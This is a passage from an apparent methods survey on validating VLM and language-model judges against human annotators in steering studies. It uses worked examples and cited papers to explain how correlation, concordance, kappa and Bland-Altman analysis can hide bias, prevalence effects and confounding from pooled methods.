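These uncertainties matter more for some results than for others. For each vector, the researchers plotted the concept rate against steering strength and calculated the area under the curve. The study's main measure is the area for a vector taken from the other modality divided by the area for one from the same modality. In UniAR, one of the three models, vectors found in text had 84% as much effect on images as vectors found in images. If the judge missed a fifth of the real changes for both kinds of vector, both areas would shrink by the same proportion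 and the ratio would stay the same.

The ratio would be wrong if the judge made more mistakes on one kind of vector than on the other. This is plausible because the two kinds can damage outputs to different degrees. In the other two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, vectors found in images harmed text fluency at middle strengths more than vectors found in text did. The 320 pairs include 80 from each of the four settings, so researchers could use the existing human answers to check whether the judge's accuracy differs between settings.

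For images, Zeng and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't rely on the judge. They made two edited versions of each unsteered image, one toward each pole, and used DreamSim, the image-similarity model from the previous section, to see which version the steered image resembled more. In UniAR, steering shifted the images toward the expected version for most concepts. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the shifts were only a few points on a 0-to-100 scale. The measure supports the judge's results more strongly for UniAR than for the other two models. However, a small visual change, such as a smile, could be obvious to people but barely affect the similarity score.

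### A VLM beside human annotators

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) compared a VLM with individual annotators and the annotators with one another. They studied FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. Their features came from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce what one part of a layer computes. They steered images by multiplying a feature's activation by a number α, where a negative α reversed the feature's contribution.

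Annotators labelled 4,099 items across ten experiments. For each item, they saw the prompt, the original image and a steered image that began from the same random noise. They answered a fixed question from a closed list of labels, without knowing which features the researchers had changed. Three annotators labelled the items in five experiments, and their pairwise κ was between 0.71 and 0.80. For the other five, the study reports the labels of a single annotator.

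A VLM, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then labelled the same images using a translation of the annotators' instructions. The table gives the VLM's average agreement with each annotator in the experiments that had three annotators.

| What the researchers tried to change | Items | VLM with annotators | Annotators with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a cat, early or late in generation | 72 | 93% | 90% |
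| Remove a baseball bat or its associations | 288 | 49% | 79% |
| Turn a dog into a cat | 144 | 87% | 85% |
| Switch between two senses of "bat" | 60 | 83% | 87% |
| Move objects to the left or right | 960 | 72% | 74% |

In four of the five experiments, the VLM agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. The exception was an experiment on prompts such as "a baseball bat on a table". Mazur and colleagues suppressed either features that fire on the words "baseball bat" or features that fire on related words, such as "batter" and "glove". They expected that suppressing the related features would change the object's identity but keep its shape, turning the bat into a plain wooden stick. The annotators judged that this happened in 87.5% of the images, compared with 37.5% for the VLM.

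Much of the difference came from 114 stick-like objects that the annotators no longer recognised as baseball bats. The VLM labelled 53 of them as clear bats. The word "bat" in the prompt may have made the VLM more likely to label a long piece of wood as a bat, but the annotators had read the same prompt. The VLM still found the expected result more often for the related features than for the others, so it agreed with the annotators on the direction of the effect but not on its size.

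An overall average would have hidden most of this problem. Weighted by number of items, agreement is roughly 70% for the VLM and 77% for the annotators, because the experiment on moving objects accounts for almost two-thirds of the items. The κ of 0.62 for cross-modal steering also averages over different concepts, so it could hide a similar failure.

A result can also be lost even when agreement is high. FLUX.1[schnell] tends to draw stop signs in red even when the prompt asks for white. To correct such errors, Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red along with three others, and compared several ways of choosing the three. Their own method traced which earlier features contributed to the red one. An alternative chose features that tend to be active at the same time as the red one. Their method produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images and the alternative did so in 76.7%,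 a difference that was not statistically significant.

The main advantage of tracing was that it destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7% for the alternative, a difference of 7.9 percentage points. When the VLM supplied the labels, the difference shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant, even though the VLM and the annotator had agreed on 88% of the labels in this experiment. They disagreed on the other 12%, which was larger than the effect the researchers wanted to measure, so the disagreements could easily hide that effect.

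Only one person's labels are available for that comparison, so we can't tell whether the annotator or the VLM was closer to what most people would see. This uncertainty also affects the results for two other image generators, FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium, where the VLM was the only rater. By its ratings, tracing reduced the destruction of objects by about 24 points in each model. Errors like those on the first model probably wouldn't erase a difference that large, but nobody has checked whether the VLM makes the same errors on the new images.

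The VLM's judgments differed from the annotator's more often for reflections. The researchers suppressed one reflection feature and generated 85 images of scenes such as a castle beside a pond. The reflection had disappeared or clearly weakened in 44 of them according to the annotator, but in only 16 according to the VLM. Suppression often left a blurred patch on the water, so the answer depended on whether the blur counted as a reflection.

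This disagreement also changed which images were included when Mazur and colleagues calculated how often the water's surface stayed intact after the reflection was removed or weakened. The surface stayed intact in 86.4% of 44 images according to the annotator's labels, and in 68.8% of 16 according to the VLM's. Both percentages were higher than those for a second reflection feature in a later layer, as the researchers had predicted, but the VLM's percentage is based on only 11 images with an intact surface.

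Questions about whole objects were much easier. In an experiment with prompts such as "a room without a cat", the VLM and the annotator gave the same answer for 99.7% of 320 images. When they counted objects, their answers matched exactly for 72% of images and were within one of each other for 96%. This suggests that a VLM can be reliable about whether a cat is present but much less reliable about whether an object is still recognisable or an effect has weakened enough to qualify.

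### Visual damage from strong steering

VLM judges seem to have a more general weakness in scoring visual defects in generated images. In *ImagenWorld*, a benchmark for generating and editing images, VLM judges' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.57 to 0.70 on broad criteria, but the judges took off too few points for visible flaws. The benchmark did not test steering, but strong steering tends to produce such flaws, including distorted faces, merged objects and patches of meaningless texture.

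In *DifFRACT*, Mazur and colleagues moved objects by strengthening a feature for "right" and reversing one for "left". This usually worked at a steering strength of α = 10. At α = 100, the annotators considered 74 of 80 images degraded, but the VLM flagged only 57. Researchers who relied on the VLM to choose a steering strength might therefore set it too high.

When Zeng and colleagues had a judge compare pairs of outputs for a concept, they instructed it to ignore quality, noting that a broken or repetitive output can still clearly show the attribute. This is reasonable for measuring the concept alone, but a ruined image can then count as a complete success. They therefore scored quality separately by showing the same Gemini model one output at a time, without the prompt or the concept. The model rated text for fluency from 0 to 2.

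The numerical scale did not work for images, because the judge gave nearly every image a 1. The researchers replaced the numbers with three verdicts, "intact", "partly broken" and "broken", and told the judge that the usual smooth, synthetic look of generated images was not damage. These changes made the scores more useful and show how sensitive they are to the rubric's wording.

According to these scores, steering damaged images less than text. Text fluency had fallen to about three-quarters of its unsteered level at the strength where the concept rate peaked, and it collapsed at higher strengths. Image quality was still about 90% of its unsteered level when the concept rate passed 90% of its maximum. The difference may be real, but a judge that overlooks visual damage would produce the same pattern. The human study of 320 pairs did not test for this, because reviewers answered only the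 question about the concept.

### When the judge also describes the effect

In the studies described so far, researchers chose the concept and the judge looked for it. A judge can also identify what steering has changed without being given a concept. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study how a language model represents its default assistant character, the roles it plays and the characters in its stories. The judge, Qwen-3.7 Max, worked only with text.

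For each SAE feature, the researchers steered the model on 12 prompts at positive and negative strengths, generating three responses each time. The judge received these 72 responses along with 36 unsteered ones. It looked for the most coherent change, described how it appeared in each of six groups of 12 responses, and listed the responses that showed it. The researchers kept a feature only if the judge found the effect in at least 10 of the 12 responses in two or more groups.

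To test the judge, Danilov and colleagues sampled 191 responses from 25 features. Two annotators independently decided whether each response showed the effect, and they agreed on 93% of the responses (κ = 0.85). The researchers used the first annotator's answers as the human reference. They weighted the results because the sample didn't contain each kind of response in its usual proportion.

The annotator confirmed 90% of the effects the judge reported (precision 0.90), and the judge found 98% of the effects the annotator saw (recall 0.98). The judge's overall accuracy was 92%, almost the same as the agreement between the two people, but the human figure appears to be a simple percentage of the sample, so the two are not exactly comparable. The judge's errors were mostly false positives, which make features look more consistent than they are. To limit this problem, the researchers also read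 the steered responses themselves for the kinds of features on which their main claims depend.

The annotators had an easier task than the judge. They read the judge's description of the effect in each group and only had to decide whether a response fitted it, without seeing the judge's verdict on that response. Reading the description may also have influenced their answers. The check provides good evidence that the judge applies its own descriptions accurately, but less evidence that someone who started with the raw responses would have described the effect in the same way, or noticed it at all.

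An accurate description also doesn't show that the effect is special to the feature. Danilov and colleagues steered the model along 50 random directions in each of three layers and put the results through the same process. The judge found effects consistent enough to pass the filter for 36, 30 and 20 of the directions in the three layers. When the researchers classified these effects by hand, most were too vague or inconsistent across groups to fit a clear category, compared with only about a quarter of the effects from real features. None of the random directions made role-play characters behave like the default assistant, as some of the real features did. Since more than half of the random directions passed the judge's filter, the evidence that those features are different comes from the comparison with random directions.

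## What Pearson, Spearman and kappa measure

The human checks described so far report correlations, κ values and percentages of agreement, which readers can't compare directly. A change in a judge's scores can leave one coefficient unchanged and reduce another to zero. Whether a coefficient supports a particular use of the judge therefore depends on which changes don't affect it.

### Three correlation coefficients

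For n outputs, Pearson's r is

r = Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(jᵢ − j̄) / √[Σ (hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ (jᵢ − j̄)²],

where hᵢ is the human score for output i, jᵢ is the judge's score, and h̄ and j̄ are the two averages. The formula compares each score only with the average from the same source. Adding 0.5 to every judge score doesn't change r, because the judge's average also rises by 0.5. Multiplying every judge score by the same positive number doesn't change it either. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, an example from *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value*, correlate perfectly even though almost every pair of readings differs.

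Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where dᵢ is the difference between the judge's rank for output i and the human rank. Any change that keeps the judge's scores in the same order leaves ρ the same. A judge could squeeze all its scores into the range from 1.9 to 2, and ρ would not move.

Kendall's τ also depends only on order, but it counts pairs of outputs:

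τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2].

C is the number of pairs that the judge and the people put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.6 means they agree on the order of 80% of the pairs. ρ has no such direct interpretation. Its formula squares the differences in rank, so one output that is far out of place lowers it a lot.

### A generous judge with a perfect correlation

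Suppose people and a judge score five steered outputs from 0 to 2, and each score is the average of several ratings.

| Output | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Judge | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Judge minus people | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The judge's scores fall on a straight line when plotted against the human scores and put the outputs in the same order, so r, ρ and τ are all 1. But the judge's average is 1.5 and the human average is 1. If a score of 1 or more counts as a success, the judge passes all five outputs and the human raters pass three. A paper that used this judge would report a success rate of 100% instead of 60%, even though the judge's scores correlate perfectly with the human scores.

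Lin's concordance coefficient, from *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989), lowers the correlation when the points leave the line on which both scores are equal. It is

ρ_c = 2s_hj / [s_h² + s_j² + (h̄ − j̄)²],

where s_hj is the covariance of the two sets of scores and s_h² and s_j² are their variances. For the five outputs this gives 2 × 0.25 / (0.5 + 0.125 + 0.25), or 0.57. (These variances divide by n. Dividing by n − 1 would give 0.61, but the difference fades in larger samples.)

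VSNi, which makes statistical software, writes the same coefficient as r multiplied by a correction for bias. The correction is 1 when the two sets of scores have the same average and the same spread. In the example r is 1, so the coefficient is below 1 only because of bias, which researchers could remove by doubling each judge score and subtracting 2. A judge with the right average and spread but an r of 0.57 would get the same concordance coefficient, and no such adjustment would help. Reporting r alongside the concordance coefficient is therefore worthwhile.

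### Plotting the differences

Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed a more direct check. For each item, researchers plot the difference between the two scores against their average. The mean difference d estimates the bias. If the differences are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation s, about 95% of them should lie between d − 2s and d + 2s, which Bland and Altman call the limits of agreement. They advise researchers to decide beforehand how large a difference they can tolerate.

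Bland and Altman (1986) compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings correlated at r = 0.94, but the limits of agreement ran from about 80 litres per minute below to 76 above, which is too wide for medical use. The correlation was high partly because the people tested varied so much. It fell to 0.88 among those with readings under 500 and to 0.90 among the rest. Mixing strong and weak steering methods in one sample can raise the correlation between human and model scores in the same way.

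For the five outputs in the table, the plot would show a mean difference of 0.5 and points that slope downward, from 1 for the worst output to 0 for the best. Subtracting 0.5 from every judge score would correct the average, but output A would still be 0.5 too high and output E would become 0.5 too low. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives a similar example with slightly modified radiology data, in which one rater scored higher than the other at the low end and lower at the high end. The plot of differences showed this, but an ordinary scatterplot did not, and ρ was 0.94.

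With single ratings of 0, 1 or 2, a plot of differences has only a few possible positions, so many points overlap. A table that counts each combination of human and judge rating shows the same information more clearly.

### Three judges, three levels

The difference between correlation and agreement matters in practice for VLM judges. *GUI-GenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators that receive a screenshot of an app and an instruction, such as clicking a button, and draw the screen that should follow. VLM judges rated each result from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Four human experts applied the same criteria to 100 samples from each of five generators. Their average ratings correlated with the VLM scores at 0.958 to 0.993, with a mean of 0.97.

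Li and colleagues warn that this is not evidence of agreement on the scores themselves. For example, in their own study, three VLMs judged the screens that one generator, Nano Banana Pro, drew for multi-step tasks. Gemini-3-Pro gave it 69, GPT-4o 88 and Qwen3-VL 92, so whatever score people would have given, at least one judge would be more than 11 points away from it.

The judges nearly agreed on some criteria. All three gave the generator at least 90 for visual quality and between 87 and 92 for reaching the goal. But Gemini gave it 57 for whether the steps followed logically from one another, while GPT-4o gave it 85 and Qwen3-VL gave it 89. Gemini also gave it far lower scores than the other two did for consistency between screens and for how plausible the interface looked.

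These differences also changed how the generators ranked. On the same tasks, Gemini scored Nano Banana Pro 11 points above the next best of 12 generators, whereas GPT-4o ranked it third. Li and colleagues don't specify which judge produced the scores in the human check, so readers can't use the mean correlation of 0.97 to decide which ranking to believe.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's κ compares categories instead of scores:

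κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which the judge and the human reference agree. The expected agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. For yes-or-no answers, p_e is the product of the two "yes" rates plus the product of the two "no" rates.

Unlike r and ρ, κ usually falls when a judge is too generous. In the table of five outputs, counting scores of 1 or more as successes gives p_o = 0.6. The judge passes all five, so p_e is also 0.6 and κ is 0. But κ measures agreement only at the threshold the researchers chose. The same scores give a κ of 0.62 with a threshold of 1.5, and 1 with a threshold of 2. Changing one of the judge's scores doesn't affect κ unless the score crosses the threshold.

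On a three-point scale, ordinary κ treats all disagreements alike, so if people scored an output 0, a 1 from the judge counts the same as a 2. Weighted versions of κ count larger gaps as worse. The coefficient also can't show which items the judge got wrong, because it depends only on how many items received each pair of scores.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used κ as well as correlation to test 54 text-only judges. Three people and each judge scored 1,994 answers to questions by comparing each answer with a correct one. Judges first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 passed. Each remaining judge's average κ with the three people then had to be no more than one standard deviation below the people's average κ with one another, and 27 passed. Han and colleagues illustrate the need for both tests with an imaginary judge that scores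 everything 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 and has an r of 0.95 but a κ of 0.45.

None of the 36 judges that passed the first test looked much like this. The 27 that also passed the κ test were the 27 with the highest correlations, so raising the correlation threshold to 0.825 would have selected the same ones. κ adds information in a few cases, all among weaker judges. Nemotron-mini-4b and Qwen2.5-7B had almost identical correlations with human scores, 0.671 and 0.670, but their κ values were 0.615 and 0.532. The argument for checking agreement separately is sound, but the check made little difference to which judges were selected in this study. A task with a correct answer and three possible scores may leave a judge less room to be consistently harsh or generous than a rubric for steered images does.

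### When almost every answer is "yes"

The value of κ also depends on how common each category is. Suppose people and a judge separately decide whether each of 100 outputs shows a concept, and they agree on 88.

| | Both yes | Both no | Only people yes | Only judge yes | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced outputs | 44 | 44 | 6 | 6 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Mostly successful outputs | 85 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 88% | 0.27 |

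With balanced outputs, each "yes" rate is 50%, the expected agreement is 0.5, and κ is (0.88 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.76. With mostly successful outputs, each "yes" rate is 91%. The expected agreement rises to 0.91² + 0.09², or about 0.836, which leaves little room for agreement above chance, and κ drops to 0.27. If the three shared "no" answers had been "yes", agreement would still be 88%, but κ would be slightly negative. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes such cases.

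Real ratings show the same effect. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses data from two examiners who decided whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. For the left eyes, they agreed on 53 of 60 dogs, or 88%, but κ was only 0.18 because almost every answer was "yes". When the researchers changed the counts to make both answers about equally common but kept the seven disagreements, κ rose to 0.77. Unbalanced categories don't always produce a low κ. Most of the right eyes also passed, but the examiners disagreed on only one of 58, and κ was 0.91.

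A low κ of this kind can reflect a real weakness in the judge. In the invented example with mostly successful outputs, a judge that answered "yes" to everything would agree with people on 91 of the 100 outputs, three more than the judge in the example. Its κ would be 0, which is fair because it can't recognise a failure. One proposed correction, PABAK, replaces κ with 2p_o − 1. It gives 0.76 for both rows of the table, but 0.82 for the judge that always answers "yes".

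Some statisticians object to how κ estimates chance agreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports Gwet's argument that the overall rates at which raters use each category are not a suitable basis for the estimate. Whether or not Gwet is right, κ values from samples with very different success rates are hard to compare.

Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting the agreement for each category alongside κ. Agreement for "yes" is twice the number of items that both raters marked "yes", divided by the total number of "yes" answers from both raters. Agreement for "no" is calculated the same way. In the invented example, agreement is 93% on successes but only 33% on failures. For the dogs' left eyes, it was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no". Readers who don't know κ can see the problem from these percentages. The problem will be common in steering studies, where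 a weak method produces mostly failures and a strong one mostly successes.

### Ties on a three-point scale

Many steering rubrics allow only the scores 0, 1 and 2, so ties are common. To calculate ρ, researchers usually give tied outputs the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. If the ten lowest-scoring outputs are tied, each gets rank 5.5.

Suppose people give ten outputs a 0, ten a 1 and ten a 2. A judge scores the same outputs from 0 to 100 with no ties and never contradicts the human order. Spearman's ρ is only 0.94, because the judge ranks outputs that people tied. The formula for τ above gives 0.69, since people tied 135 of the 435 pairs. A common variant, τ_b, corrects for ties by replacing the denominator with the geometric mean of the number of pairs people don't tie and the number the judge doesn't tie. It gives 0.83. Because the same scores can give such different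 values, a paper that reports a rank correlation should name the version.

Ties also reduce the evidence behind a coefficient. If people give 25 of 30 outputs a 0 and the other five a 2, every pair that isn't tied includes one of those five. A judge that matches all 30 scores has a ρ of 1. If it gives one of the five a 0, ρ falls to 0.88, and if it gives two of them a 0, ρ falls to 0.75.

When both raters use only two categories, ranking the answers just replaces the two values with two others, and r, ρ and τ_b are always equal. This helps in interpreting the results of *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that combine several reference images into a new one. VLM judges answered yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it preserved a detail from a reference. Five people answered the same 5,924 questions on 800 images without knowing which model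 had made them. Their majority answer was the human reference.

| VLM judge | κ | r | ρ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.642 | 0.643 | 0.862 | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.618 | 0.621 | 0.834 | 85.4% |
| Doubao-1.8 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.784 | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.472 | 0.475 | 0.725 | 80.0% |

If r and ρ were both calculated from the individual answers, they would be identical. Zheng and colleagues don't say what they ranked, but they probably calculated ρ after combining the answers into a score for each image or some larger group. Combining answers lets some errors cancel out, which would explain why ρ is higher. A reader who saw only Gemini's ρ of 0.862 would think its individual answers matched the human ones much more closely than its κ of 0.642 supports.

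For yes-or-no answers, r and κ are equal when the judge and the annotators say "yes" equally often. The two values are close here, so Gemini was probably neither much stricter nor much more lenient than the annotators. Its agreement and κ imply that about 59% agreement would be expected by chance, which fits a "yes" rate of roughly 70%. A judge that always said "yes" would therefore have agreed with the annotators about 70% of the time, compared with 85% for Gemini.

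The choice of coefficient also affects how the judges compare. GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead of Gemini on percentage agreement, but Gemini is ahead on the other three measures. GPT-5.4 and Doubao-1.8 have almost the same κ but clearly different values of ρ.

### Ranking outputs and ranking methods

Researchers often use a judge to decide which steering method works best, but its agreement with people on individual outputs doesn't show whether it can do this. Suppose people pass 80 of 100 outputs from method A and 20 of 100 from method B. A judge that disagrees with them at random on 30% of the outputs would pass about 62 from A and 38 from B. Its agreement is only 70%, with a κ of about 0.40, yet it still ranks the methods correctly. It also shrinks the gap between their pass rates from 60 percentage points to 24.

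A judge with excellent agreement can also rank two methods in the wrong order. Suppose people pass 60 of 100 outputs from method A and 55 of 100 from method B. The judge matches them on everything except eight failures from B, which it passes because B's mistakes look convincing. It agrees with people on 96% of the outputs, with a κ of 0.92, but it ranks B above A, by 63 passes to 60. Averaging over many outputs mostly cancels random errors, but it doesn't remove errors that favour one method.

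To check whether a judge ranks methods as people do, researchers can calculate ρ across methods, using the judge's average score and people's average score for each method. Each method then counts as one item, so there are usually few items. If a judge ranks four methods exactly as people do, ρ is 1. But four methods have only 24 possible orders, so a judge that ordered them at random would also get a ρ of 1 about 4% of the time.

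A random ordering of five labellers has a 1 in 120 chance of matching a given ranking exactly. In the comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, SigLIP and human workers ranked five labellers in the same order for the vision transformer, so their agreement is unlikely to be luck. For ResNet-50, their rankings have a Spearman ρ of 0.70, which a random ordering would match or exceed about 12% of the time.

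Ranking a longer list of methods can also be an easy test. In *MDMR-Bench*, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.4 judged the same images from ten generators, using the same questions. Their rankings have a ρ of 0.96 and a τ of 0.91, calculated from the published scores. But Gemini scored six commercial models between 77 and 89 and four open ones between 28 and 52, and almost any judge could tell those groups apart. The judges disagreed about fourth, fifth and sixth place, where Gemini's scores were within 1.3 points of one another. GPT-5.4 also scored all ten generators lower than Gemini did, by up to 4 points, which ρ and τ don't measure. Comparing the two judges with each other can't show which is closer to human raters.

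### Matching the measure to the question

Several of these problems disappear if researchers decide what they will use the judge's scores for before they choose a coefficient.

| Use of the judge's scores | What to report | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Put outputs in order | ρ or τ across outputs | Scores that are all too high or too low |
| Estimate human scores by rescaling the judge's | r across outputs, with the rescaling formula | Whether the formula also works for other methods |
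| Decide whether each output passes a threshold | κ at that threshold, with counts of both kinds of error | Errors that don't cross the threshold |
| Report a success rate or an average score | The judge's figure minus the human figure | Errors that cancel out |
| Compare methods | The gap between methods according to the judge and according to people | Errors that affect the methods equally |

A judge with a poor κ can still give the right success rate. In the prevalence example with a κ of 0.27, the judge and the people each passed 91 of the 100 outputs, because the judge's six false passes balanced its six false failures. However, the judge would be of little use for finding the outputs that failed.

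Steering studies often use the same scores to choose a steering strength and then to report the average score at that strength. A high ρ between the judge's and people's average scores for each strength would support the choice of strength but not the accuracy of the reported average, which could still be half a point too high, as it was for the five outputs in the first example.

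## Reading one result, a correlation of 0.73 over 75 steered outputs

Kachko and colleagues found that human and judge scores for 75 steered outputs correlated at ρ = 0.727 and r = 0.747. These values are well above the r of 0.58 in the original *AxBench* check, but the two studies used different mixtures of outputs, and the mixture can affect a correlation as much as the quality of the judge does.

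### Eighty outputs from four methods

Kachko and colleagues compared four ways of making a VLM write about a concept. LENS, their own method, moves activations toward the centre of a region. Prompting names the concept in the prompt. DiffMeans adds a direction computed from 72 sentences about the concept and 72 neutral ones. VL-SAE adds a direction taken from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers took 20 outputs from each method, and ten of the 40 annotators rated each output.

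Annotators gave each text a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it represented the concept, and another for fluency. The researchers averaged each score over the ten annotators and took the harmonic mean of the two averages. A perfectly fluent text would score 0.36 if two annotators saw a weak link to the concept and the other eight saw none. The median score was 1.64 for LENS, 1.43 for prompting, 0.31 for VL-SAE and 0.30 for DiffMeans.

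The researchers then matched each human score to a judge score. Nine of the 80 outputs shared a steering configuration with at least one other output, forming four groups. Averaging the scores within each group left 75 items for the correlation.

Kachko and colleagues call the correlation moderate and write that it supports the automated evaluation "while motivating independent human validation". The limitations they list include the use of only two VLMs, the reliance on models for labels and steering scores, the small number of human-rated outputs, and weaker steering in late layers.

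### What people and the judge scored

The paper's "VLM judge", Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored only text. The lack of image input probably mattered little here, because the steered models received a neutral grey image whenever the researchers changed activations at image positions.

The study didn't check the labels directly, because the annotators never saw the image patches and text snippets behind them. For prompting and DiffMeans, the label itself defined what the output should be about, so those 40 outputs don't test whether the label described a region correctly. A high score for a LENS output is indirect evidence for its label, since moving toward the region produced text that fitted the label, but the same text might fit a broader or narrower label just as well.

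Human raters and the judge model are also likely to agree more often on the concrete concepts the selector model preferred than on vague ones, so the correlation may overstate agreement for the regions the selector did not choose.

The paper also doesn't make clear whether each human rating was compared with the judge's score for the same output or with an average over eight outputs. In the automated evaluation, the judge scored eight generations for each configuration and the researchers averaged the scores, whereas the annotators rated a single output. The researchers merged outputs with the same configuration, which suggests they used the average, because outputs with their own judge scores wouldn't need merging.

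This difference could lower the correlation even if the judge made no mistakes. Suppose all eight generations are fluent but only four contain the concept. The average concept score is 1, the average fluency score is 2, and the judge's overall score is 1.33. A person who rates one of the eight will give it either 2 or 0. If the reported correlation compares scores of this kind, the judge may agree with people on the same text better than 0.73 suggests.

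### How precise the correlation is

A correlation of 0.73 means that a straight line fitted to the judge's scores accounts for about 53% of the variance in the human scores (0.73² ≈ 0.53). Predictions from that line would typically miss by about two-thirds as much as guessing the average human score for every output. Some of that error comes from noise in the human scores, though averages of ten ratings are less noisy than single ratings.

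Another 75 outputs of the same kind would give a somewhat different correlation. Researchers usually estimate how different with Fisher's transformation, because correlations near 1 have a skewed distribution. It converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which is roughly normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of outputs. For r = 0.747, z is 0.966 and the standard error is 1/√72, or 0.118. The 95% interval for z is 0.966 ± 1.96 × 0.118, which runs from 0.735 to 1.197. Converting both ends back with

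r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1)

gives an interval of about 0.63 to 0.83 for r. A common adjustment for Spearman's ρ makes the interval slightly wider, from about 0.59 to 0.82.

With few items, even a very high correlation can have a fairly wide confidence interval. *FindLink* (2026), which evaluates how well language models assess scientific connections, compared a language-model judge with three reviewers on 12 systems. The judge's and reviewers' average scores for each system correlated at r = 0.958, with a Fisher interval of 0.854 to 0.989, but one system received 3.48 out of 5 from the reviewers and 2.25 from the judge.

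Fisher's method assumes that the outputs are independent and that the scores are roughly normal. The outputs in the LENS study may share concepts, and their scores probably cluster at the low and high ends, so the intervals are approximate. A bootstrap avoids assuming normality by repeatedly drawing samples from the observed outputs and recalculating the correlation.

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, steered language models toward explaining things by analogy. A text-only judge and 15 people rated the quality of the analogies, and their scores for 90 items correlated at ρ = 0.663, with a bootstrap interval of 0.534 to 0.763. Fisher's method gives almost the same interval, about 0.52 to 0.77. Both methods assume that the next sample will have the same make-up as the first, so in the LENS study, half of the outputs would again come from two methods that mostly failed.

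### Combining strong and weak methods

The two weak methods had medians of about 0.3, while LENS and prompting had medians of about 1.5. A judge could achieve a high correlation just by distinguishing between these two groups.

Suppose half of the outputs average 0.3 and the other half 1.5, according to both the judge and people. Within each half, both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, but the judge's scores are unrelated to the human ones. The overall average is 0.9, and each half lies 0.6 away from it. The difference between the halves therefore contributes 0.6² = 0.36 to the variance of each set of scores and the same amount to their covariance. The spread within the halves adds 0.35² = 0.1225 to each variance and nothing to the covariance. Pearson's r is the covariance divided by the variance, which is the same for both sets of scores, so

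r = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.1225) = 0.75.

This matches the reported correlation, although the imaginary judge can't tell a better output from a worse one within either half. Spearman's ρ is also 0.75 if the judge and people both rank every output in the weak half below every output in the strong half, but their rankings within each half are unrelated.

The example is only an illustration. Kachko and colleagues report no correlations within methods, so readers can't tell whether their judge behaves this way. The conclusion also depends on the assumed spread within each half. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 0.35, an overall r of 0.747 would require a correlation of about 0.38 within the halves, which would mean the judge had some real ability to compare similar outputs.

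Small changes to the example show how little the overall figure reveals about the judge.

| Version of the example | Overall r |
|---|---|
| Original version | 0.75 |
| Only a tenth of the outputs come from the weak group | 0.51 |
| The judge gives 0.3 to every weak output and 1.5 to every strong one | 0.86 |
| The judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with people's within each group | 0.87 |

The judge in the second row is no worse than in the original version, but the sample contains fewer failures. The judges in the last two rows have almost the same correlation, even though one can only distinguish the weak group of outputs from the strong group, while the other can also compare outputs within each group. The cruder judge does better than the original one because it adds no random variation.

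The same effect appears in real data when researchers combine responses to different prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four text responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The overall correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores.

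The overall correlation can be split into two parts:

r = r_b √(b_h b_j) + r_w √(w_h w_j).

Here r_b is the correlation between the groups' averages, and r_w is the correlation within groups. b_h and w_h are the shares of variance between and within groups for the human or other reference scores, and b_j and w_j are the same shares for the judge's scores. In Landesberg's data, differences within prompts made up 26% of the variance in the judge's scores and 19% in the reference scores. The second part is therefore 0.27 × √(0.19 × 0.26), or about 0.06. The other 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had better responses on average, which doesn't help choose among responses to the same prompt. When the judge chose the best of four responses, it got only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice, partly because it used only about 20 different scores and so often produced ties.

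Researchers who evaluate machine translation already distinguish these kinds of correlation. *Ties Matter* (2023) lists three: the correlation over all translations, the average correlation within each source sentence, and the average correlation within each translation system. The last would correspond to a correlation within each steering method. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) found that different correlation measures ranked automatic metrics differently, especially when the measures grouped the scores differently.

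Some steering studies give only the overall figure. For example, *MetaSteer* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with those of one human annotator on 25 outputs from each of two earlier studies. It reports a single intraclass correlation of about 0.70 for all 50. If one study's outputs were generally better than the other's, that difference may account for part of the agreement.

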